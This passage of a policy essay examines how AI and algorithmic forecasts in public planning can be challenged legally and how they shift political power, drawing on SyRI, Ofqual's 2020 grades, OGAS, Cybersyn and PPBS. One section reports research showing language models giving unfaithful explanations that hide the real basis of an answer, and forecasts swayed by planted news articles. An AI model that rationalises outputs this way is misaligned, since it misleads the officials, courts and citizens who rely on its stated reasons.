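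The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that fighting it could justify some intrusion. They did not find that SyRI discriminated. But officials had used it only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas, and the judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. Because the model was secret, nobody could tell whether the safeguards against this were adequate. That was the main reason the challenge succeeded, although such secrecy would normally have defeated it.

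The court rejected the two individuals' claims as inadmissible but ruled on those of several campaign groups, including Privacy First. Challenges to planning forecasts would often have to come from similar groups, because few people can show that a particular forecast harmed them.

### England's exam grades

In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Schools submitted the grades they thought students would have achieved, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to adjust these grades based on each school's past results, so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years. According to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), Ofqual considered the schools' grades "optimistic" and calculated that they would have raised the share of A and A* grades to 37.7%.

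The adjusted A-level grades, which universities use for admission, came out on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that the model lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades (39.1%), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the students had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Students protested in the streets. On 17 August, before any court had ruled, Ofqual announced that everyone would receive the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* concedes that the adjustment "did not command public confidence". No independent body had found the model to be wrong. But hundreds of thousands of students had learned on the same morning that it had given them a lower grade than their teacher had, and those grades would decide their university places within days.

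The protest ended the use of the model but did not necessarily make the results fairer. Critics had said the model favoured private schools, partly because very small classes kept their teachers' grades. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019 at private schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and state-funded. In the final results, which were almost all teachers' grades, the share rose by 17.1 points at private schools and 9.7 at the colleges. The gap between them widened by 7.4 points, compared with 5.2 under the model. Ofqual attributes some of the difference to private schools having more students near the top grades.

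### Decisions about a person and forecasts for a country

| | Motorway | Nuclear waste | Fraud model | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know about it? | Yes | Yes | Only through a notice in the official gazette | Yes |
| Could they see the method? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on results day |
| Could they object? | Yes | Yes | Groups could, two individuals couldn't | Through their schools |
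| Did anyone independent judge the method? | No | Only whether it was reasonable | The court found it couldn't | No |
| Result | Minister won | Agency won | Law had no binding effect | Withdrawn in four days |

Disclosure helps, but it didn't decide these cases, since the people who could see most of the method lost and those who could see none of it won. The two successful challenges concerned judgements about named people, while the two failures concerned forecasts behind national programmes.

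Long-range forecasts are harder to challenge than decisions about individuals, partly because of the law. The Dutch state had to justify interfering with people's right to private life, but Bushell could complain only about the procedure because nobody has a right to an accurate traffic forecast. Evidence is also harder to find. A student knows how well she was doing in chemistry, but nobody has personal knowledge of traffic fifteen years ahead. A bad grade also immediately harms somebody who can complain, while the people a railway will serve in 2045 may be children now or live somewhere else.

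Judges are more confident ruling on whether the state treated a person fairly than on how a country should plan its roads. Some deference to ministers is right, because elected politicians should make national choices. It becomes a problem when ministers have themselves deferred to a forecast, because then no elected politician has really made the choice.

Four famous cases from three countries can't show how often challenges succeed, and many people fail to overturn decisions about themselves. But these cases probably understate how hard it is to challenge a plan, because in each one the state did something people could object to. If a low growth forecast persuades a ministry not to build a railway to a town, the ministry takes no land, so it holds no inquiry and notifies nobody, and the residents have no decision to appeal against.

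### What current law covers

#### The European Union

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act is strictest on "high-risk" systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, including education, employment, policing and migration. National planning is not among them. The entry on critical infrastructure covers components that keep roads or power supplies safe, not forecasts of how many roads to build. The entry on democratic processes covers systems meant to influence how people vote.

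The entry on public services covers systems that assess whether a person is eligible for essential help. The European Commission interprets it narrowly, excluding software that only recommends which office should handle an application, because it doesn't evaluate the applicant. A forecast of how many homes a town needs doesn't evaluate anybody either, though it may affect whether thousands of people can find a home. The Act entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but only if the decision relied on a listed system.

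Even the listed systems have more time to comply. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days before that, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have until August 2030, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software.

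#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty to link these subjects in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. They judge that the treaty and the EU's AI Act both focus mostly on harm to individuals and on particular uses, and provide few tools for failures that affect whole institutions. The treaty requires governments to protect democratic processes in general terms, but its remedies are for violations of human rights, so a town that lost its railway because of a bad forecast would first have to identify which human right the forecast had violated.

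#### Britain and the United States

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain as relying on its existing regulators and the United States as having no comprehensive federal AI law. Both countries have rules that require some disclosure.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires British departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Its wording is broad enough to include some planning forecasts, so it is wider than the EU's list. But it is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and a published record doesn't entitle anyone to a hearing.

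Britain's planning law also keeps much of the motorway case's division between national policy and decisions on individual projects. Under the Planning Act 2008, ministers set out the need for roads, railways or power stations in national policy statements, after public consultation and scrutiny in Parliament. Anyone who wants to challenge a statement in court has six weeks. Those who later decide on a particular project may disregard objections to the merits of the national policy. A farmer who first hears of the forecast when surveyors arrive will probably be years too late to challenge it.

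American agencies publish inventories of the AI they use. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also requires steps such as testing and impact assessment for "high-impact" uses. It defines these mainly by their effects on rights, safety and access to services, so a growth forecast might not qualify. People can still sue over the environmental study behind a large project, but in a 2025 case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what such studies should cover.

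Freedom of information laws in both countries help people find out which forecast a government used, but they include exemptions for internal policy advice and commercial secrets. An AI forecast bought from a supplier to advise ministers could fall under either exemption.

### What language models change

Bushell's experts could take the Red Book, apply its curve to the traffic counts and get the department's answer. A language-model forecaster may give a different answer each time, because it chooses its words partly at random and may find different documents. If the rule is to build a railway once the forecast reaches 70%, and the model's answers average 68% with a standard deviation of four points, about three runs in ten would reach 70%. If the ministry ran the model once and got 70% or more, an objector who repeated the run would probably get a figure below 70%, and both figures would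 be genuine outputs of the same system.

A rule could fix this by using the average of 25 runs, which would reach 70% by luck less than 1% of the time. Somebody would still have to save the exact model, its instructions and the documents it read. Suppliers regularly withdraw old models, so the one an objector wants to test may no longer run anywhere.

Secrecy also becomes harder to overcome. The Dutch state knew how SyRI worked and chose not to disclose it. A ministry that rents a language model usually doesn't know what text the supplier trained it on or why it gives the answers it does, so even if a court ordered the ministry to disclose everything it had, the explanation would be incomplete. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, but this doesn't give the public access to it. Guzman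 Piedrahita and colleagues use the term "unauditable authority" for the combination of opaque systems, restricted access and more decisions than overseers can examine.

Written reasons raise the hardest problem, because courts rely on them. In the nuclear waste case, the judges looked for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. A language model can write a fluent connection for almost any figure, whether or not it reached the figure that way. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with models that are now outdated. They gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and the models then leaned towards A on new questions. Their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list such unfaithful reasoning among the things that make institutions harder to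 hold to account.

The model's stated reasons have some value, since in the tests with planted news articles they usually included the false article that had changed the forecast. But an objector who refutes all of them may still not have addressed the real cause, and the ministry can ask the model for new reasons within seconds.

### The case for a logged model

Officials' reasons have the same weakness, since people also justify their decisions afterwards. Auditors can't retest an official as they can a model, and the law often protects officials' judgement from any scrutiny. In the motorway case, Diplock treated the knowledge of the minister's civil servants as the minister's own and held that the minister had "no obligation to disclose" their advice to objectors. The Red Book was open to criticism only because its method was written down.

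On this view, an AI forecaster that keeps a full log would be an improvement. The log would show what officials asked, which documents the system read, every answer it gave and which one they used. An objector could correct an out-of-date census figure and rerun the forecast to see whether it still reached 70%. A judge could order the same test without understanding the model, much as a court can order a second blood test without understanding the chemistry. England's exam model gives the argument some support, because critics could identify a specific rule, the exemption for small classes, within hours of the results, which nobody could do with the separate judgements of thousands of teachers.

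The argument is sound if the government keeps the log, preserves the model and gives objectors access to both while they can still change the plan. But the Dutch government refused to show judges SyRI's model, although it could have, and the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor is confidential. Where a government does grant access, reviewers could test a forecast far more thoroughly than Bushell's lawyers could have, even if the inspector had let them question every witness.

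Rerunning a model tests only what it already includes. A resident can lower the number of commuters in the railway forecast and see the benefits fall. But if the forecast leaves out the bus routes that would close, no rerun will count the loss of her bus, and she will need a hearing where she can dispute the question the forecast was set up to answer.

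## Political analysis: who gains power from controlling the forecast

A resident whose lost bus is missing from the railway forecast can't add it unless the people who framed the forecast agree, which gives them power over her. Critics argue that AI forecasting would concentrate this power, by the following steps:

- Whoever sets the questions and sees the results first decides which options everyone else considers.
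- Rivals without the same data, computers and staff can't produce a forecast of their own.
- Choices that suppliers made when they built the system become part of government policy.
- A government that needs fewer experts has fewer people who could object.

The opposing view is that AI makes forecasts so cheap that legislators, opposition parties and citizens can have their own.

### Setting the question and seeing the answer first

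The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks most predictions in politics are "power plays in disguise". Her example in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation about her book of the same name, is a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything. The executive wants to sell AI, and people who believe the prediction buy it. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* retells her story of Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer killed but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so the king let him live. Louis could not test the forecast without risking his own life, and he had no second astrologer to ask.

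Véliz goes too far when she treats accurate predictions about people as a sign of manipulation. Everyone who will be 25 in 2045 is already alive, and a statistician can count them without manipulating anyone. She objects mainly to predictions about individuals and accepts forecasts about whole populations, such as those for public health or supply chains. Most planning forecasts are about whole populations, but her point about power still applies to them.

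A ministry can exercise that power with perfectly accurate forecasts. Suppose the town's council has three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Railway | Bus road | Nothing |
| B | Bus road | Nothing | Railway |
| C | Nothing | Railway | Bus road |

The ministry has time to forecast only two of the options, and the council votes between those. If the two are the railway and doing nothing, groups B and C vote to do nothing. If they are the railway and the bus road, A and C choose the railway. If they are the bus road and doing nothing, A and B choose the bus road. Any of the three can win, depending on which one the ministry leaves out. Real councils seldom split this neatly, but an option without a forecast is at a disadvantage in any council that expects numbers.

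Seeing the results early also gives officials an advantage. Until 2017, British ministers and their officials could see many official statistics up to 24 hours before publication, which gave them time to prepare an explanation before the public saw the figures. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice for its own figures after statisticians campaigned against it. A ministry with its own forecasting system could see the results months before anyone else.

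Most AI systems pursue a measurable objective, such as clicks on a website. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues that disputes about AI usually arise because people disagree about the objective, not because the system failed to achieve it. In his account, whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective.

### Rivals who can't answer

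Kasy calls data, computing power, expertise and energy the "means of prediction". For the railway, the ministry can link tax, school and land records, while an opposition party has only published tables. Residents can't weaken the ministry's position by withholding their own records, because a model that learns patterns from many people can predict one resident's behaviour from her neighbours' data. Kasy concludes that individual privacy rights give people little say over what others do with the predictions.

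The size of a rival's disadvantage depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Kasy cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and E is the error that no model can remove. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about twelve times as much data. Kasy sees the resulting race for scale as the reason a few companies now control the leading models. A rival who only needs to be nearly as good is at less of a disadvantage, because with a tenth of the data, its error from limited data is only 1.9 times as large. The formula describes how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to forecasts for towns.

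An opposition party could therefore forecast almost as accurately as the ministry in general and still lack the specific records that settle an argument, such as how many local workers commute by bus. It also needs someone who can explain a rival figure to a committee. Over-optimistic International Monetary Fund forecasts are harmless in advanced economies, which have many other forecasters. That fits this step of the argument, although those countries also differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

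### The supplier's choices

Developers write rules for how their models should behave, including which requests to refuse and how to treat disputed subjects, and train the models to follow them. A government that buys a model also gets these rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this "normative centralization", the movement of decisions about values from elected officials to developers. They compare it with SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages. A country excluded from SWIFT knows that somebody is putting pressure on it, whereas a model's defaults influence its buyers gradually and the buyers may never notice.

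Suppose a developer trains its model to stay away from contested political proposals. A town's planning office asks the model how to pay for a new railway, and the answer includes fares, borrowing and a grant, but not a tax on the landowners whose property will rise in value. The officials may then never discuss the tax, even though nobody at the developer has a view about the town and the model is working as intended.

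Buyers can change a model's defaults through their own instructions, extra training or the contract. The defaults have the most influence where the buyer lacks the staff to change them or has nobody responsible for deciding what they should be. Governments can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained system, and run it themselves. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see this as a real counterweight, and one country could adapt a model for a group of neighbours. But the chips still come from a narrow supply chain, ready-made commercial products are easier to buy and maintain, and the neighbours would have to agree on whose values the model should reflect.

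A supplier can also charge more once a government depends on it. If a ministry replaces a forecasting team that cost £3 million a year with a system rented for £500,000 a year, the supplier can raise the rent to almost £3 million once the team has dispersed, or higher still, because rebuilding the team would take years. Using several suppliers, as the UAE does, limits this risk, though by less if they all build on the same few models.

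### Fewer people who could object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and people who dislike what a government is doing can withhold some of that help. If AI does the work, citizens lose some of that leverage, even if elections continue. The paper says AI appeals to rulers partly because, unlike officials, it doesn't build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction.

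Analysts who see a forecast before the public does can object to a bad plan. If each analyst working on a badly flawed plan has a 2% chance of objecting in a way that reaches parliament or the press, the chance that at least one of a hundred does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With ten analysts and an AI system, it is about 18%. This assumes that the analysts decide independently. If they all fear the same punishment, as Chinese demographers did, a hundred may be no more likely than ten to produce an objection.

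Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and often give them little say. Researchers dispute how much of this is due to oil. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions scenarios of gradual disempowerment more broadly and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

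AI progress has not stopped so far, and a modest version of the argument is enough for planning. Forecasting teams are tiny compared with armies or tax offices, so replacing them would not end a state's dependence on its citizens. It would remove people who know which assumptions are weak, and a ministry could replace them with systems it can buy today. But officials who can obstruct a bad plan can also obstruct a good one to protect themselves, as Soviet ministries did when engineers tried to put the planned economy on a computer network.

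### The Soviet network

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for managing the Soviet economy, later known as OGAS. Existing telephone lines would connect one computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 centres in other large cities, and those to up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Any terminal could contact any other, so the design was not purely hierarchical. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash. He calculated that planning on paper would require almost forty times as many planners by 1980.

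The agencies that held the information resisted the plan. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the main opponents were the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, and the two central agencies feared losing influence. By Glushkov's own account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, warned the premier, Alexei Kosygin, that party leaders would use the system to check how well Kosygin's government ran the economy. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970 while both Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were away. The historian Benjamin Peters wrote that the meeting left it "neither fully rejected nor approved", as quoted in Danny Reviews' review of his book on the project, *How Not to Network a Nation*. The party congress of 1971 backed only local systems.

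Those local systems were built, and a declassified CIA study describes them as ranging from simple automated bookkeeping to complex networks for collecting and distributing economic data. Ministries developed their own systems, many of which could not exchange information with one another. Each ministry therefore gained better knowledge of its own factories without any new duty to share it.

In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* (Hutchings), Peters describes the Soviet state as an informal "heterarchy", in which several institutions with overlapping authority competed with one another. He rejects the idea that it was too rigid a hierarchy to build a network. The American forerunner of the internet, by contrast, grew out of state-funded cooperation. On the website CaMP Anthropology, Peters explains that the Soviet economic bureaucracies could resist reform because they were free to pursue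 their own interest in the status quo.

OGAS is good evidence that officials regard control of information as power, since they fought a project that their own ideology favoured. It can't show what a working network would have done, because nobody built one. But it does show that even a dictatorship can't centralise forecasting just by deciding to. Resistance from ministries may offer less protection now, because Glushkov needed them to hand over their data, while a modern cabinet office can often link tax, benefit and company records that the state already keeps on computers.

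### Chile's control room

Chile's Project Cybersyn began in 1971, after Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many of the country's largest firms. New East Digital Archive describes it as an attempt to rationalise and democratise planning through a nationwide network of telex machines, which sent typed messages. The historian Eden Medina tells its story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

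The British management consultant Stafford Beer designed the system to leave decisions with the factories wherever possible. Each factory would send a few figures a day, such as output and absences, to a computer in Santiago. Software made a short-range forecast of each figure and checked whether new figures departed from the forecast. If something looked wrong, the factory's managers were warned first and had a set time to fix the problem. If they failed, the warning went to the officials responsible for their industry, and then further up. Beer also wanted workers to help draw the models of their own factories.

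The government connected many state firms by telex, ran early versions of the software and built a prototype operations room for viewing charts, but the room never came into regular use. Medina found that the engineers who modelled the factories dealt mostly with managers and that workers seldom took part.

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring down the government. Officials in Santiago used it to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and to direct the trucks still running. Traffic reached about two thousand messages a day. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the project ended.

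The central government gained the most from Cybersyn, and workers gained little. Coordination from Santiago during the strike was a reasonable response to an emergency, but it showed how easily Beer's design could be used for central control. Factories received warnings first only because the software delayed passing them up, and whoever ran the computer could have removed that delay. Medina argues more broadly that designers can build political values into a system, but that later users and governments can undo them. The project lasted about two years and never ran in full, so it can't show whether Beer's safeguards would have held in calmer times.

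Any promise that a forecasting system will serve local councils first has the same weakness. A council is safer if the law gives it the right to see the forecast early, or if it holds its own copy of the model.

### Program budgeting in Washington

The US government came closer to making analysis the basis of its spending. In 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) with the help of economists from RAND. Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force had each asked for money for staff, equipment and buildings. The new system grouped spending by purpose, such as deterring nuclear attack, and projected costs at least five years ahead. It also compared different ways of achieving the same end, so the secretary's analysts could compare a Navy missile with an Air Force bomber that did the same job.

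In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. They had to define their programmes, write analyses of the alternatives and submit multi-year plans to the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office. Many lacked the data and trained staff, and Congress mostly went on appropriating money under the old categories. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, although the Pentagon kept a modified version for decades.

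Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist and the best-known critic of program budgeting, wrote in 1966 that it had an "extreme centralizing bias" because it moved power from bureaus to departments and from departments to the president's budget office. It centralized power in the Pentagon for several years, because McNamara's young analysts could overrule generals who had no comparable studies. The services then hired their own analysts and learned to argue in the same terms. In 1969 a new defence secretary gave the services back much of the initiative in drawing up plans.

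This is the clearest of the three cases because the system operated for years and the balance of power visibly shifted. Controlling the analysis gave the centre more power while others had no analysts, but that advantage shrank once they had their own. The services were unusual rivals because each had a large budget, friends in Congress and the right to take part in the decision. A town threatened with losing its bus routes does not have these advantages.

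Wildavsky also blamed the system's failure on the calculations it required, which he thought neither people nor machines could perform. That obstacle may no longer exist, because AI can produce in an afternoon the analyses that agencies in the 1960s could not complete.

### Whether a planner can know enough

Economists had already argued for decades about whether such calculations were possible. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not plan rationally, because without markets for machines and materials it would have no prices for comparing their uses. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would raise the price of steel if factories ordered 120 tonnes and mills offered only 100, and lower it if steel piled up. Lange argued that markets find prices the same way, so the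 board would need no more information than a market does.

Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main difficulty was gathering the facts that go into the equations, not solving them. These facts are scattered among millions of people, and much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle this week. The people who have it often can't write it down, but prices let them use it without reporting it to anyone.

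Shortly before he died in 1965, Lange wrote that computers had settled the dispute, because a planner could put the equations into an electronic computer and "obtain the solution in less than a second". He also argued that markets respond to present conditions and are a poor guide to investments that change an economy over decades. In planning those investments, he thought, the computer would do something that markets had never done.

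People now make similar claims for AI. In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted that data would allow planned economies to grow over the next three decades. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can record local knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and process far more of it in one place, which makes centralized decision-making more attractive.

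AI has overcome some of the objections. Computers now solve planning problems with millions of unknowns, so calculation is no longer the obstacle. Collecting scattered knowledge has also become easier, since a language model could interview every shopkeeper in the town and summarise their answers.

The forecasts still depend on people telling the truth. Soviet managers hid spare capacity because planners who discovered it raised the next year's target. A shopkeeper who wants the railway has a similar reason to exaggerate how well trade is going, and the model that interviews her can't easily check.

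No one can collect knowledge that does not exist yet, such as whether a firm will move to a particular town in 2038. Kasy makes a statistical version of this point about economic forecasting, noting that there is only one case of the United States after the 2008 financial crisis and that better algorithms can't supply a second. Markets plan badly over decades, as Lange argued, but that doesn't mean computers can do it well.

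Governments have left many decisions to firms, councils and households partly because ministers could not know enough to make them. If ministers come to believe that AI gives them that knowledge, they lose a practical reason to leave those decisions to others, even if the belief is wrong.

### The case for shared forecasting

The present distribution of forecasts is already very unequal. Ministries, banks and large companies can pay for analysis, while most councils, small parties and residents' groups can't, so anything that makes forecasts cheap may help the outsiders most. Suppose the cost of a serious forecast falls from £50,000 to £500:

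| Forecasting budget | Forecasts at £50,000 each | Forecasts at £500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, £5 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Town council, £5,000 | 0 | 10 |

The council can now commission ten forecasts on a railway about which it previously had to take the ministry's word. The ministry gains little from its ten-thousandth forecast, so although its lead grows from 100 forecasts to 9,990, a simple count overstates how much the change favours the centre.

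Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so its effect depends on who that is. In a legislature, for example, members' offices could use AI to turn party leaders' instructions into bills, which would strengthen the leaders. The offices could also use it to draft their own proposals and to read what thousands of constituents have written to them. Schneier and Sanders would rather see a legislator write a bill with a trustworthy AI tool that only the legislator controls than with the help of lobbyists.

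Legislators are starting to use AI. Schneier and Sanders report that a fifth of staff in American state legislatures used it by the end of 2024 and another two-fifths were considering it. The Scottish Parliament is funding open software for public deliberation. In Japan, the party of Takahiro Anno, a member of parliament, builds its own tools for talking with voters. Another of their examples, a French model that helps handle amendments to bills, came from the government's tax administration, so a parliament that relies on it gains little independence from the executive.

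*Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) proposes that governments share what they know. Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy at Downing Street, wants every ministry to publish a model of what it thinks causes what in its field, based on research, current data and practitioners' experience, with language models to combine them. For the railway, the transport ministry would have to show why it expects a new line to bring people and jobs, and the town could dispute each causal link. Mulgan argues that shared intelligence is sometimes much more valuable than hoarded intelligence. Economic policy already works roughly this way. Governments publish their fiscal forecasts, independent institutes examine them, and ministers expect to have to defend the assumptions.

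Mulgan also describes a case in which the public helped set the questions. In 2015 the Dutch government asked people what they wanted science to find out, publicising the request on daily television talk shows and at music festivals. A task force grouped the 11,700 questions people sent in into 140 key questions and 25 themes, which have since guided research funding. A ministry could do the same before commissioning a regional forecast, though someone would still have to group the questions, and one about a single bus route could easily be lost in a theme called "mobility".

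The optimists have a stronger case with commercial AI than they would have had with earlier computers. Only the state could have built OGAS, but anyone can subscribe to a leading language model, and ordinary chatbots forecast nearly as well as specialised systems.

### The conditions that decide it

Both sides agree that a forecast is a source of influence, but they differ over whether outsiders will be able to use one, which depends partly on access to the data. A council with a good model but only published tables can question the ministry's reasoning but not its figures for local commuting. Ministries usually refuse access because the records are personal, which is a fair concern. But Kasy describes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the published results whether a particular person's record was in the data. Models can still learn reliable patterns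 from such data. Kasy argues that protecting privacy therefore does not prevent harm, since an insurer could use the patterns to refuse cover. But the technique could also help a council, because the ministry could share the patterns without exposing anyone. It works less well for small towns, where the noise is large compared with the counts.

Outsiders also need a model that makes different mistakes from the government's, which is hard to find when the leading models share so many errors. An opposition party that rents the same model as the ministry can find errors in the ministry's inputs and ask questions the ministry avoided, but its forecasts will probably repeat the model's errors and defaults. Cheap access to one supplier's model therefore does less to spread power than optimists suggest, and a few independent human forecasters become more valuable.

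Public ownership is often proposed as a way to end dependence on suppliers. It is practical, since a group of Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open language model with documented training data, in 2025. But public ownership alone does not spread power, because who gains control depends on which public body owns the system. OGAS and Cybersyn were both public projects, and each would have been controlled by its country's central government.

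The best example of a legislature with its own forecaster is the US Congress, which created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 during a dispute with President Nixon over who controlled spending. When President Clinton proposed a national health insurance plan in 1993, his administration forecast that it would reduce deficits by about $59 billion over six years. The office, which both parties trusted to a fair degree, estimated in early 1994 that it would increase them by about $74 billion. The plan failed later that year for many reasons, but the president could not settle the argument with his own numbers. The Dutch planning bureau is part of a ministry but does some of the same work for opposition parties, so legal independence can partly substitute for a legislature having its own forecaster.

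Kasy would give the people affected a say, either through panels of citizens chosen by lot, like juries, or through a system in which people vote on each issue or lend their vote to someone they trust. He argues that people don't need to understand the algorithm, because its objective is simple enough to debate. In a review of Kasy's book, Autor (2026) agrees, and observes that nobody has to be an automotive engineer to vote on who should have right of way at a crossing. Autor expects many readers to be sceptical of the remedy, given the condition of Western democracies, and notes that Kasy does not fully answer whether the problem is specific to AI or common to all concentrated corporate power.

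Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe experiments in which representative groups of the public drafted the rules for a language model. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with developers' rules and showed less bias. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with a planning forecast, but it would be simple to design. A panel of residents could choose what the railway forecast counts, including lost bus journeys, before the ministry runs it. Kasy warns that powerful interests often overrule panels that are only consulted. The ministry would therefore have to agree beforehand to publish the panel's version alongside its own and to delay its decision until councillors had seen both.
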